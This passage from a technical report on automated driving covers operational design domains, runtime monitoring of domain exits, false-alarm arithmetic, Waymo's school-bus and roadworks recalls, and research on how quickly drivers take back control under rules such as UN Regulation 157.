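The share of driving time that a domain covers is its availability. Take a feature with five conditions: an approved road, suitable traffic, daylight, dry weather and a vehicle ahead. Suppose that each one holds for 80% of a person's driving time and that the conditions are independent, meaning that whether one holds has no bearing on the others. All five then hold together for

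0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about 33% of the time. The driver does the other two thirds, even though no single condition looks demanding. With ten such conditions, availability falls to about 11%. To keep five independent conditions available for 80% of the time, each would have to hold for almost 96% of it.

Real conditions are rarely independent. Winter evenings tend to be dark, cold and wet together, so the times when the requirements for light, warmth and dryness fail overlap, and less driving time is lost than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests. The exact calculation multiplies the probability of each condition given that the earlier ones hold. If it is light 80% of the time, dry for 90% of the daylight hours, and warm enough for 90% of the dry daylight hours, all three conditions hold about 65% of the time. If the conditions were independent and each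 held 80% of the time, the figure would be 51%.

Correlation between conditions can also limit when drivers can use a feature. Drive Pilot, a feature for traffic jams, needs slow traffic but excludes roadworks and accidents, which cause many jams. Drivers therefore can't use it in some of the traffic that is slow enough.

If five conditions are each met 80% of the time, availability could be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how the conditions are correlated. It would be 80% if all five always failed at the same time, and zero if the failures never overlapped, because five separate gaps of 20% add up to 100% of the time. To work out availability, a maker therefore needs records of which conditions occur together on its customers' trips, not just separate statistics on weather, traffic and daylight.

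Availability can't exceed the share of time that the rarest condition is met. If suitable traffic occurs 10% of the time and the other four conditions are each still met 80% of the time, independently, availability is about 4%. Making the car work at night would raise it to about 5%, while doubling how often traffic is suitable would raise it to about 8%. These figures are illustrative, but they may explain why Mercedes-Benz raised the system's speed limit before it tackled darkness or rain.

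A percentage also doesn't show how the time is divided. A third of a two-hour journey could be one 40-minute stretch, which is long enough to watch a programme, or 20 two-minute stretches, which are of little use.

### Why makers keep domains narrow

Narrow domains are common because they are easier to test. ISO has makers derive their test scenarios from the domain, so leaving out a condition removes the tests involving it. For example, five attributes with four possible values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but allowing only two values of each leaves 32. Engineers don't test every combination equally, but the work still shrinks quickly. A maker can start with a small domain, gather evidence and then widen it. Mercedes-Benz followed this approach when it set a target of 130 km/h by the end of the decade.

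The maker also has to test the boundary. The ISO draft recommends tests inside the domain, across its edge and outside it, where the feature should not engage. A car that works only in dry daylight behind another vehicle will reach its limits more often than one that also works in the rain, and at Level 3 each exit requires a handover to a human. Narrowing the domain therefore makes it easier to show that the car drives safely within it, but makes safety depend more on the handovers.

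Some domains are too narrow for the level the maker wants. Betz and colleagues found that a Level 4 feature confined to the motorway makes little sense, because the passenger may be asleep when the motorway ends. The domain needs to include at least the exits and service areas, so that the car has somewhere safe to take the passenger. J3016 treats level and domain as independent, but in practice a higher level may need a wider domain.

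### Where written domains fall short

According to the ISO draft, no domain will in practice cover everything a car may meet where it operates. ASAM therefore aims for a more limited completeness, in which every attribute in the chosen taxonomy is marked as inside or outside the domain. A program can check this, but it has no variable for anything the taxonomy leaves out. Under the restrictive default, anything left out is outside the domain, yet the car may encounter it while every listed attribute is still in range. Makers can add attributes later, though often only after an unexpected event has shown that they were needed.

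PAS 1883 treats all attributes as equally important and arranges them in a tree, which makes them easy to find but doesn't show which ones interact. Someone has to notice that speed matters more on a wet road and write a rule for it. Without that rule, the maker in ISO's example could only ban rain or limit the car to 40 km/h in all weather, and either choice would rule out driving that the car could do safely. A list of 50 attributes contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, too many for engineers to examine by hand, so they have to use judgement and testing to find the combinations that matter.

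Vague thresholds weaken even a simple condition. The California DMV's (2023) permit for Drive Pilot excludes "heavy rain or heavy fog" without giving a number, along with any weather "determined to impact performance". The last clause is circular, since it excludes whatever the car handles badly. The owner's manual is stricter about precipitation but no more exact, warning that any kind may stop the feature.

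Numeric limits help, but they need a measurement period. A brief downpour can exceed a limit of 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour even when the average for the hour stays low. The ISO draft therefore lets makers set a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. It also requires the definition to be objective and understandable to the user. These aims can conflict, because a rate of rainfall that software can work with is not something a driver can measure by looking through the windscreen.

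J3016 acknowledges that some limits reflect revenue or risk management rather than what the car can do. The industry group AVSC (2020) says only that makers define the domain "based on numerous factors". The ISO draft leaves the boundary to the manufacturer's discretion and mentions comfort and legal compliance as well as safety. Drive Pilot has both legal and commercial limits. Its first speed limit in Germany, 60 km/h, was the legal maximum at the time, according to Mercedes-Benz. In the United States, the feature also needs online traffic and map services, which the owner must pay to extend after the initial term.

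Drive Pilot is unavailable both when an owner's subscription has lapsed and during a snowstorm, but only the snowstorm makes it dangerous to use. A written domain does not usually record the reason for each limit, so a regulator or insurer who wants to know what a car can safely do would need the maker to supply those reasons.

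## Noticing that the system has left its domain

A written operational design domain protects people only if the car can detect when it is about to leave that domain. SAE International expects Level 3 and 4 features to do this themselves but lets the manufacturer choose the method.

The draft domain standard from ISO outlines a way for a car to check whether it is still in its domain. The car measures the conditions around it, which ISO calls the current operational domain, and compares them with the written domain. Suppose again that D is the set of situations in the domain and s is the actual situation. The car estimates s from sensors, maps and data links, so it can only test whether that estimate, ŝ, is in D. If the estimate is wrong, the car can leave its domain without raising an alarm, or raise an alarm while still inside it.

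*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) presents a safety argument for driverless trucks that run between depots. The maker has to show separately that the truck classifies each condition correctly and that it recognises that it has left its domain when the classified conditions break a rule. The paper suggests that after launch the maker track measures such as how often the truck fails to detect snowfall.

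### Maps, sensors and self-diagnosis

Position is the easiest condition to check. The car works out where it is from satellite signals and nearby landmarks, then looks the place up on a map of approved roads. A clock is enough for a time-of-day limit. Maps go out of date, though, and roadworks can appear overnight.

The system needs sensors to detect weather and visibility, and many domain limits exist because of what those sensors can't do. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, gives the example of cameras that work poorly when bright sunlight strikes them at an angle. Other limits come from the vehicle itself, which, for example, needs more distance to stop on a wet or icy road.

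The car also has to check its own condition. In one of SAE International's examples, a faulty brake caliper makes a car pull to the left in stop-and-go traffic. At Level 2, the driver notices and corrects it. A Level 4 system has to detect the pull, steer against it and continue in a restricted "limp-home" mode until it reaches a minimal risk condition. This kind of failure is not a domain exit, but a failure can hide one, because a car with a dirty or broken sensor can no longer check whatever that sensor was measuring.

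These checks cover only conditions that somebody thought to list. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to cover the rest by measuring how far the car's current inputs differ from its software's training data.

### Foreseeable exits, sudden exits and brief lapses

The end of a motorway is marked on the car's map, but a fog bank or a crash scene usually isn't. This mostly affects how much warning the car gets. At 95 km/h it covers about 26 metres a second, so it has about 76 seconds' notice if the map shows the motorway ending two kilometres ahead, but less than six seconds' notice of fog that its sensors detect at 150 metres.

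Under the ISO draft, the monitor should therefore forecast the boundary early enough for the car to request a human takeover, begin a safe stop or switch to a mode with lower performance. Slowing down is sometimes enough. ISO's example car has a lower speed limit in rain, so it can return to its domain by braking when a shower starts. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes a shift in research from treating the domain as a fixed description of where a car may operate to using it as a live input that limits what the car does before its driving becomes unsafe.

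Someone or something still has to drive after a system suddenly leaves its domain, so J3016 lets the system briefly operate outside that domain while performing the fallback.

Some changes are too brief to count as exits from the domain. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway feature whose domain requires clearly visible lane lines. Where the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature uses its map, its other sensors and the vehicle ahead to stay in its lane until they return. When the lines later disappear for longer, it issues a request to intervene. Without this tolerance, the driver would have to take over whenever the lines briefly faded. But J3016 lets the system determine when a lapse has become an exit, so outsiders can't easily check afterwards whether the car should have handed over control. A time limit written into the domain, which the ISO draft permits, would give investigators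 a measurable standard for checking this.

Sharp thresholds cause their own problems. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a domain that ends when the delay on a data link exceeds 250 milliseconds. If the delay hovers around that figure, the car may cross the boundary repeatedly without detecting it. Engineers commonly prevent this with two thresholds, so that the car leaves its domain at 250 milliseconds, say, and does not re-enter until the delay drops below 200. An undetected exit may have no visible effect at first, because the car might still drive well even though it can no longer be relied on to stop safely when a fault occurs.

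### Inputs unlike the training data

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) diagrams the whole world, the domain within it, and the software's learned model of the domain, which covers parts of the domain poorly. An input can therefore be inside the domain but unfamiliar to the software, such as an overturned caravan on a dry motorway at noon. Conversely, a motorway just beyond the approved stretch looks ordinary, and the car needs a map to detect that it may not drive there.

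Engineers can't easily make the two boundaries match. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out, in a study of camera-guided aircraft landing, that engineers often choose machine learning because nobody can fully specify the operating conditions.

Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detector that ignores what the scene looks like. It tracks how wrong the car's predictions are about where other road users will go. The starting point is a standard statistical method called CUSUM, which keeps a running total of evidence:

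Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[g(εₜ) / f(εₜ)])

Here εₜ is the prediction error at time t, f(εₜ) measures how common an error of that size is in familiar traffic, and g(εₜ) measures how common it is in unfamiliar traffic. An error more typical of unfamiliar traffic raises the total S, and one more typical of familiar traffic lowers it, though never below zero. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold, which usually takes a run of unusual errors rather than a single one.

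Guo and Su found that prediction errors fall into two groups, small ones in easy traffic and large ones in difficult traffic. A single threshold is therefore either too sensitive in one setting or too slow in the other. Their method estimates which group the latest error belongs to and judges it by that group's standards. The number of vehicles, their speeds and the look of the map did not reliably indicate a change between the groups.

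They tested the detector with two prediction programs and three sets of recorded traffic. To create unfamiliar situations, they altered the recorded paths from a chosen moment onwards, within the limits of how real vehicles move. The detector scored an unfamiliar moment higher than an ordinary one 93% to 95% of the time, compared with 87% to 89% for the single-threshold version. It took about 8 to 12 time steps to respond, depending on how much information it had about the disturbance, with a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%.

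However, averaged over the detector's possible settings, only about 11% to 20% of its alarms were true. This was still more than double the figure for the older version. Unfamiliar moments were rare in the data, so false alarms outnumbered them even when the false-alarm rate was low. The disturbances were also artificial and had a definite start, unlike fog that thickens over several miles.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural-network detectors from its method because each would need its own training, safety case and operating domain.

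### Language models as domain sensors

Carmakers normally have to train a new detector for every condition they add to a domain. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by using vision-language models, general-purpose AI models that accept pictures and text. An engineer describes a condition in words, and the model checks whether it appears in the picture.

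The researchers, several of them at Volkswagen, collected ten pictures for each of 232 conditions, from lane markings to hail. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o all 232 names in one list, it identified the labelled condition in 40% of the pictures. They then split the list among five prompts, one each for signs, markings, scenery, weather and conditions such as illegible signs, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. This raised the score to 73%. With a prompt that made it recheck its answers, the model scored only 36%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73% with the best prompts, while Molmo, a smaller open model, scored 45%.

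Ünal and colleagues concluded that 73% was too low for a sensor on board a car, but good enough for surveying a route in advance, when a person can correct the mistakes. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the score is probably out of date. Even with a better model, though, the test could count only missed conditions and not false alarms, because each picture had a single label.

They could count both missed objects and wrong detections on another collection of street photographs, which had fewer and more familiar categories. GPT-4o missed about 8% of the objects, and 18% of its detections were wrong. Gemini missed only 2%, but 29% of its detections were wrong. In a domain monitor, each wrong detection could trigger an unnecessary fallback, which is itself a hazard in dense traffic.

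Test results are easy to misread when they don't include a false-alarm rate. The crash-warning model in *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) raised an alert before 88.9% of 2,211 simulated collisions, on average 7.3 seconds ahead. But every clip in that test ended in a crash, so a model that alerted constantly would have scored 100%.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a car is leaving its domain in 0.1% of the minutes it drives. Its monitor detects 99% of these exits and gives a false alarm in 1% of all other minutes. In 100,000 minutes there are 100 exits, of which the monitor catches 99. The other 99,900 minutes produce 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true is

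99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

If p is the share of minutes with an exit, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]. When p is small, f affects this share far more than d does.

| Monitor | Exits missed, out of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 minutes | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 0 | 999 | 9% |
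| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 10 | 100 | 47% |
| Two independent monitors that must agree, each with 99% detection and 1% false alarms | 2 | 10 | 91% |

Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but makes it miss more exits from the domain. Requiring two monitors to agree looks much better, but only if their errors are independent, and two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen will tend to be wrong together.

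A longer list of conditions produces more false alarms, because each condition can trigger its own. If there are 20 independent conditions and each triggers a false alarm in 1% of minutes, there will be at least one false alarm in 18% of minutes. To keep the total at 1%, each condition would need a rate of about 0.05%.

Alarms are more likely to be true in a narrow domain because the car leaves it more often. If exits occurred in 5% of minutes, 84% of the original monitor's alarms would be true, but the driver would also have to handle far more alarms.

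In the original example, the system raises a false alarm about every 100 minutes, while a real exit happens about every 17 hours. False alarms this frequent defeat much of the purpose of a Level 3 feature, which is to let the driver do something else. A driverless taxi that stopped at each alarm would make about ten unnecessary stops for each necessary one.

False alarms also wear down trust, and people tend to respond slowly, or not at all, to a warning that is usually wrong. Drivers may mistake a real exit from the domain for a false alarm, since the car might be reacting to a sensor fault or a film of water that they can't see.

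People can also be misled when the monitor gives no alert. This monitor misses one exit in 100, or about one every 1,700 hours of driving. Someone who used the feature for an hour each working day would typically go more than six years without a missed exit, and could reasonably come to believe that the monitor never fails.

### Failing inside the domain: Waymo and school buses

Even a perfect domain monitor detects only when a system has left its domain. It would not detect a car driving badly in conditions its maker approved, as driverless taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, did around school buses.

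American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and state laws generally require other traffic to stop. In autumn 2025 a driverless Waymo taxi passed a school bus in Atlanta while the bus's stop arm was out. NHTSA opened an investigation that October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

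According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars were stopping for school buses and then setting off too soon. Waymo had programmed them not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

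Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

The software in this account erred in how it weighed one rule against another. The cars had not left their domain. They were on approved streets, and they slowed or stopped for the buses. No component had broken either, so neither of J3016's triggers for the fallback was present.

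An incident after the fix had a different cause. The system identified the right question to ask, but a person answered it incorrectly. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The road was dry, the sky clear and the speed limit 35 mph. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

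Austin's school district had by then counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had done so. The district was in effect asking for a smaller domain. A car can check the time almost without error, so this limit would be much easier to enforce than a rule about lights and stop arms. But it would also leave other customers without the taxis at those hours, and it would not cover buses on school outings at other times.

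In November 2026 NHTSA began a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix therefore did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the period since has been much longer. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

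### Conditions a car cannot sense

A car may be unable to detect the condition that puts it outside its domain. Sometimes the condition disables the sensor needed to detect it, as when thick fog hides the road signs and lane lines that a camera would use to judge how far it can see. In other cases, no sensor measures the right thing. A camera can show the surface of a puddle but not its depth, and a car may have no direct evidence of ice until its wheels slip.

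In other cases the evidence is visible but the software doesn't recognise it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April 2026 when its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned motorway roadworks in Phoenix. On 18 May seven more drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the software might have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or might have failed to recognise the roadworks. A car can't follow a rule against entering roadworks if it doesn't recognise them. Waymo restricted motorway driving until 25 June, when it began to resume with new software and better advance information about planned closures.

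If a car can't measure a condition, its maker can substitute one that the car can check. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. That same day, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at places and times with a higher risk of flooding. The cars then no longer had to judge the water on those roads correctly. But such a substitute rules out many roads that stay dry, and it misses a flood from a burst water main on a sunny day.

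The system can also treat missing information as an exit from its domain, so a car that can't tell whether the road is icy behaves as if it is. This applies the restrictive default for written domains while the car is driving. It protects against unmeasured dangers only if the maker has listed them, and any gap in the data could cause a false alarm.

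## Handing control back to a human

A Level 3 car that is about to leave its operational design domain has to hand control back to its fallback-ready user, who may be watching a film. For more than a decade, researchers have measured how long people need to take over and how well they drive afterwards.

### The steps of a handover

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its user reads on a tablet. A handover then has six steps:

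1. Trigger: the car detects a fault, or detects or forecasts a domain exit.
2. Request: it sounds an alarm and displays a symbol, and it may also vibrate the seat.
3. Return of attention: the user looks up from the tablet to the road.
4. Grasp of the situation: the user works out what is around the car, what has gone wrong and what to do about it.
5. Control: the user deliberately steers or brakes, and the automation switches off.
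6. Stable driving: the user's steering and speed settle down to normal.

These steps can overlap, and some people grab the wheel before they understand why. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on handovers and noted that people's hands reach the wheel about equally fast in very different situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore measure takeover time from the request to the first conscious input. Researchers usually count an input as conscious if the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%.

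The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the car reaches its limit. Whatever remains of it after the takeover is a buffer for carrying out the manoeuvre:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

A driver who uses three seconds of a seven-second budget to take over has four seconds left to change lanes or stop. Takeover time alone is a poor measure of safety, because a driver who brakes hard without checking the mirrors or swerves into another car can also have a short takeover time.

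The fourth step is the hardest to measure. In ordinary driving, people build a picture of the traffic over several minutes, but a fallback-ready user has to do so in seconds while also starting to drive. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) describes the result as a sudden spike in workload.

### Receptivity and its critics

Under J3016, the fallback-ready user has to be receptive, meaning able to focus attention reliably and appropriately in response to a stimulus. For example, if the glass falls out of a side mirror while a Level 3 feature is driving on a clear motorway, the user doesn't have to notice, because the fault is not obvious and doesn't affect the car's driving. But a driver using adaptive cruise control has to watch for problems without waiting for an alert.

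The standard's example of receptivity is noticing a ringing telephone, but a person can answer a telephone without knowing what happened in the previous ten minutes, whereas a driver who takes over at speed needs to know whether there is a lorry in the next lane. Receptivity as J3016 defines it gets the user through the third step of a handover, the return of attention, but the fallback also depends on the next two steps. The standard assumes that the user is qualified and able to drive, but the only time it sets for understanding the situation is the "at least several seconds" for which the system must keep driving.

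The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the difficult ones. Operators who seldom control the process by hand lose practice, and they know little about its current state when something goes wrong. Her argument applies even to a person who responds to every alarm immediately, and it also bears on people who approve AI agents' actions.

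In 2019, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the 1978 scale of automation, criticised the Level 3 definition for relying on the user to respond in time, which nobody can guarantee. They analysed alternatives in which the car acts by itself if the user doesn't respond. J3016 describes such a function, a "failure mitigation strategy" that stops the car in its path after a prolonged lack of response. However, it assigns this function to the vehicle rather than the automated driving system, and does not require it for Level 3.

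In the standard's defence, receptivity is part of a role that the design relies on, and defining that role does not imply that everyone will perform it well. Experiments are needed to test whether people can be relied on in this way.

### Five or seven seconds before a crash

In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) tested drivers who were unaware of what was happening on the road. They put BMW employees in a simulated self-driving car travelling at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway, told them that the system was flawless, and gave them an absorbing visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed a crash blocking the lane. An alarm sounded at the same moment, either five or seven seconds before the car would have reached the crash (167 or 233 metres at that speed). The drivers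 could brake or move into the empty middle lane. A comparison group drove the same route by hand and got no alarm. The analysis covered 28 drivers with automation and 13 without.

Drivers with a five-second warning first braked after 2.1 seconds on average, and those with a seven-second warning after 3.1 seconds. The second group therefore used about half of their two extra seconds to decide what to do and had the rest for the manoeuvre. The drivers with the shorter warning generally reacted worse, and three of them made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

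Drivers given either warning still drove worse than the group driving by hand. Peak acceleration, a measure of how violently someone brakes and swerves, averaged 6.8 m/s² after a five-second warning, compared with 2.9 m/s² for manual drivers who had the same time. With seven seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8 m/s². Most drivers in both automated groups changed lanes without looking over their shoulder, so they could have hit any vehicle in their blind spot.

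Gold and colleagues deliberately created a worst case. An obstacle that appears without notice is harder to handle than the end of a motorway, which the car can announce in advance. The groups were also small, with only five manual drivers in the five-second comparison, and most participants were young. Even so, the experiment shows that a driver can respond to an alarm within a few seconds, as expected under J3016, and still drive badly.

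### How long the steering takes to settle

The last step of a handover takes much longer. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) studied 37 experienced drivers in a University of Leeds simulator, on a motorway with a 70 mph limit. The automation switched itself off every six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more.

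Whether the automation switched off on a timetable or because drivers had looked away from the road, they made few steering corrections in the first ten seconds, then a burst of them, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds. Drivers kept their eyes on the road more steadily when the switch-off was timetabled, probably because they expected it. When it happened because they had looked away, they took 15 to 20 seconds to refocus on the road, and their attention kept wandering after that.

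This comparison is biased because the second system handed over control when the driver wasn't looking. The 40-second result suggests that drivers are least capable just after a takeover, which is when the car has reached something it could not handle. It doesn't mean that a Level 3 car has to give 40 seconds' notice. The automation in this experiment gave no advance warning, so the 40 seconds were counted from when the driver already had control, and a driver can stay in lane during that time while making more corrections than usual.

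### The spread of takeover times

Most early experiments on handing back control used emergencies. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied routine handovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. They asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control while reading a newspaper or watching the system. Drivers took significantly longer when they were reading. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and the researchers urged designers to plan for this range instead of the average.

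The slowest drivers might have taken over sooner if a collision had been imminent. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a finding that drivers typically take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to take over without time pressure than with it. Yet many real domain exits also appear to the driver to involve no immediate danger. For example, a car may reach the edge of its mapped area on a clear road, where the only sign of urgency is the alarm.

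*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments on cars at Level 2 and above, with 4,556 participants. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The mean was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable danger. Age had no consistent effect.

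The researchers also compared conditions within the same experiment, which separates the effect of one factor from the others.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
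| A request, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer experiments.

Drivers who are given more time to take over use more of it, as they did in the BMW simulator, so a slow takeover can mean the driver is being careful. The delay from holding something is more worrying, because many people would want to use phones and tablets in a Level 3 car. Looking at a mounted screen added much less time.

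A driver may need more than 2.72 seconds to take over. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that the analysis used group averages, so some individuals could have been far slower, and that it measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. It notes that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Groups with longer average times also had a wider spread.

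Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a time limit well above the average can still be too short for a sizeable minority of drivers. Suppose, as an invented example, that the times average 5 seconds with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, and that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Half of all drivers then take over within 3.9 seconds, but about 9% need more than 10 seconds, twice the average.

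Simulator results may also be misleading, and only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Liang and colleagues found that 1,143 takeovers in data from four manufacturers took an average of 1.14 seconds, much less than the simulator average. This is somewhat reassuring, but the average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers took.

### Sleepy drivers

A fallback-ready user has to stay awake, which is hard in a car that drives itself for an hour in the evening. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when an alarm wakes a sleeping driver in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*. They asked 24 people to sleep no more than four hours the night before, and then to nap in a simulated car for 20, 40 or 60 minutes while electrodes recorded their brain activity. When the car needed a driver, it raised the reclined seat, sounded a warning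 and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds.

The drivers only had to press a button on a straight, empty road, but they took significantly longer to do it after waking from the lightest stage of sleep than when they were already awake. After deeper sleep, the delay was not statistically significant, but the drivers' brains still showed the slow waves typical of sleep while their hearts beat faster than normal. Tomzig and colleagues call this combination an arousal paradox and suspect that it comes from the stress of having to act while half asleep. Drivers woken from deeper sleep also made more driving errors. The researchers concluded that a car should avoid waking people from these stages, or else give them enough time to recover before they drive.

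The stage of sleep just before the alarm mattered much more than the length of the nap. A camera that only measures how long the eyes have been closed would therefore miss much of what determines how well the person will drive. Level 3 cars are supposed to prevent such naps by noticing when the user starts to doze. A car would also have to recognise states other than sleepiness. *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving*, a 2026 review, lists distraction, fatigue, anger and frustration among those that can impair a takeover.

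### The ten-second rule

J3016's "several seconds" is too vague for a regulator who has to approve a car. UN Regulation 157, which governments adopted in June 2020, is more precise. It covers automated lane keeping, the type of feature that most Level 3 cars have offered, and calls the request to take over a transition demand. The car must keep driving after issuing one. If the user doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting its emergency stop, unless it has a severe failure. The alarm must intensify within four seconds of the demand and include something the user can feel, such as vibration.

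The regulation originally limited these features to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but the ten seconds have stayed the same. The distance covered is the speed in metres per second multiplied by ten:

- 60 km/h: (60 ÷ 3.6) × 10 ≈ 167 metres
- 130 km/h: (130 ÷ 3.6) × 10 ≈ 361 metres

For a foreseeable exit, such as the end of a motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the boundary even if nobody responds. If it holds its speed for the ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 200 metres from 60 km/h, including 35 metres of braking, and more than 520 metres from 130 km/h, including 163 metres of braking. A digital map can easily provide that much notice, but many car sensors cannot reliably detect things that far ahead.

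A car that first detects a hazard five seconds away cannot give the user ten seconds' notice, so it has to brake, steer or otherwise cope until the user takes over. The ten-second rule therefore mainly constrains the car, which has to drive acceptably for ten seconds in conditions that may already be outside its operational design domain. As this period gets longer, a Level 3 feature comes closer to needing the abilities of Level 4.

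The ten seconds that the rule provides are slightly more than researchers recommend on average, but they would not have been enough for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds, and researchers recommended allowing a further 6 seconds on average, for a total of 8.65 seconds.

A longer fixed warning isn't necessarily better, because users may mistake a request that comes long before any visible danger for a false alarm and ignore it. The right length also varies with speed and with the person. Liang and colleagues cite one experiment in which seven seconds suited speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h, and another in which older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. They propose that the car predict each user's takeover time and add a buffer. This is fairly easy when the user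 is holding a tablet, which a camera can see. Predicting how quickly someone will understand a traffic situation is much harder, and an underestimate would give a short warning to someone who needs a longer one.

### The case for Level 3

Supporters of Level 3 can reply that few of these experiments reproduce the conditions in which the Level 3 cars sold so far drive themselves. Gold and colleagues tested an emergency at 120 km/h, while the first Level 3 cars drove themselves only in slow traffic. A car has a quarter as much kinetic energy at 60 km/h as at 120 km/h. In a jam, the surrounding vehicles are usually slow too, and stopping in the lane is much less dangerous than on a fast road.

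Regulation 157 also requires the car to monitor whether the user is receptive. The car has to check that the user is in the seat with the belt fastened, and look for signs of availability such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it hasn't found at least two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it must warn the user, and if the user doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. With the ten-second wait after the demand, the car could take about 55 seconds in the worst case to start stopping after the user's last signs of availability. The car is still driving itself during this time, so the delay is dangerous only if something happens that the car can't handle.

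The automatic stop addresses much of Inagaki and Sheridan's criticism. A user who never responds ends up in a stationary car, which is still risky but far better than a moving car with nobody driving. The stop can't correct a fast but bad takeover. Once the user has braked or turned the wheel, the car has done what the rule requires, even if the user has not yet seen a motorcycle alongside.

Practice also makes takeovers faster. In *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, 20 people travelled through rush-hour traffic near San Francisco in a car with simulated automation, and they took over faster as they gained experience. This agrees with the one-second improvement between first and second takeovers in the 129 experiments. Users of a very reliable feature would seldom practise an unexpected takeover, so they would benefit less. A maker could schedule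 regular drills, although customers who bought the feature to avoid driving might not welcome them.

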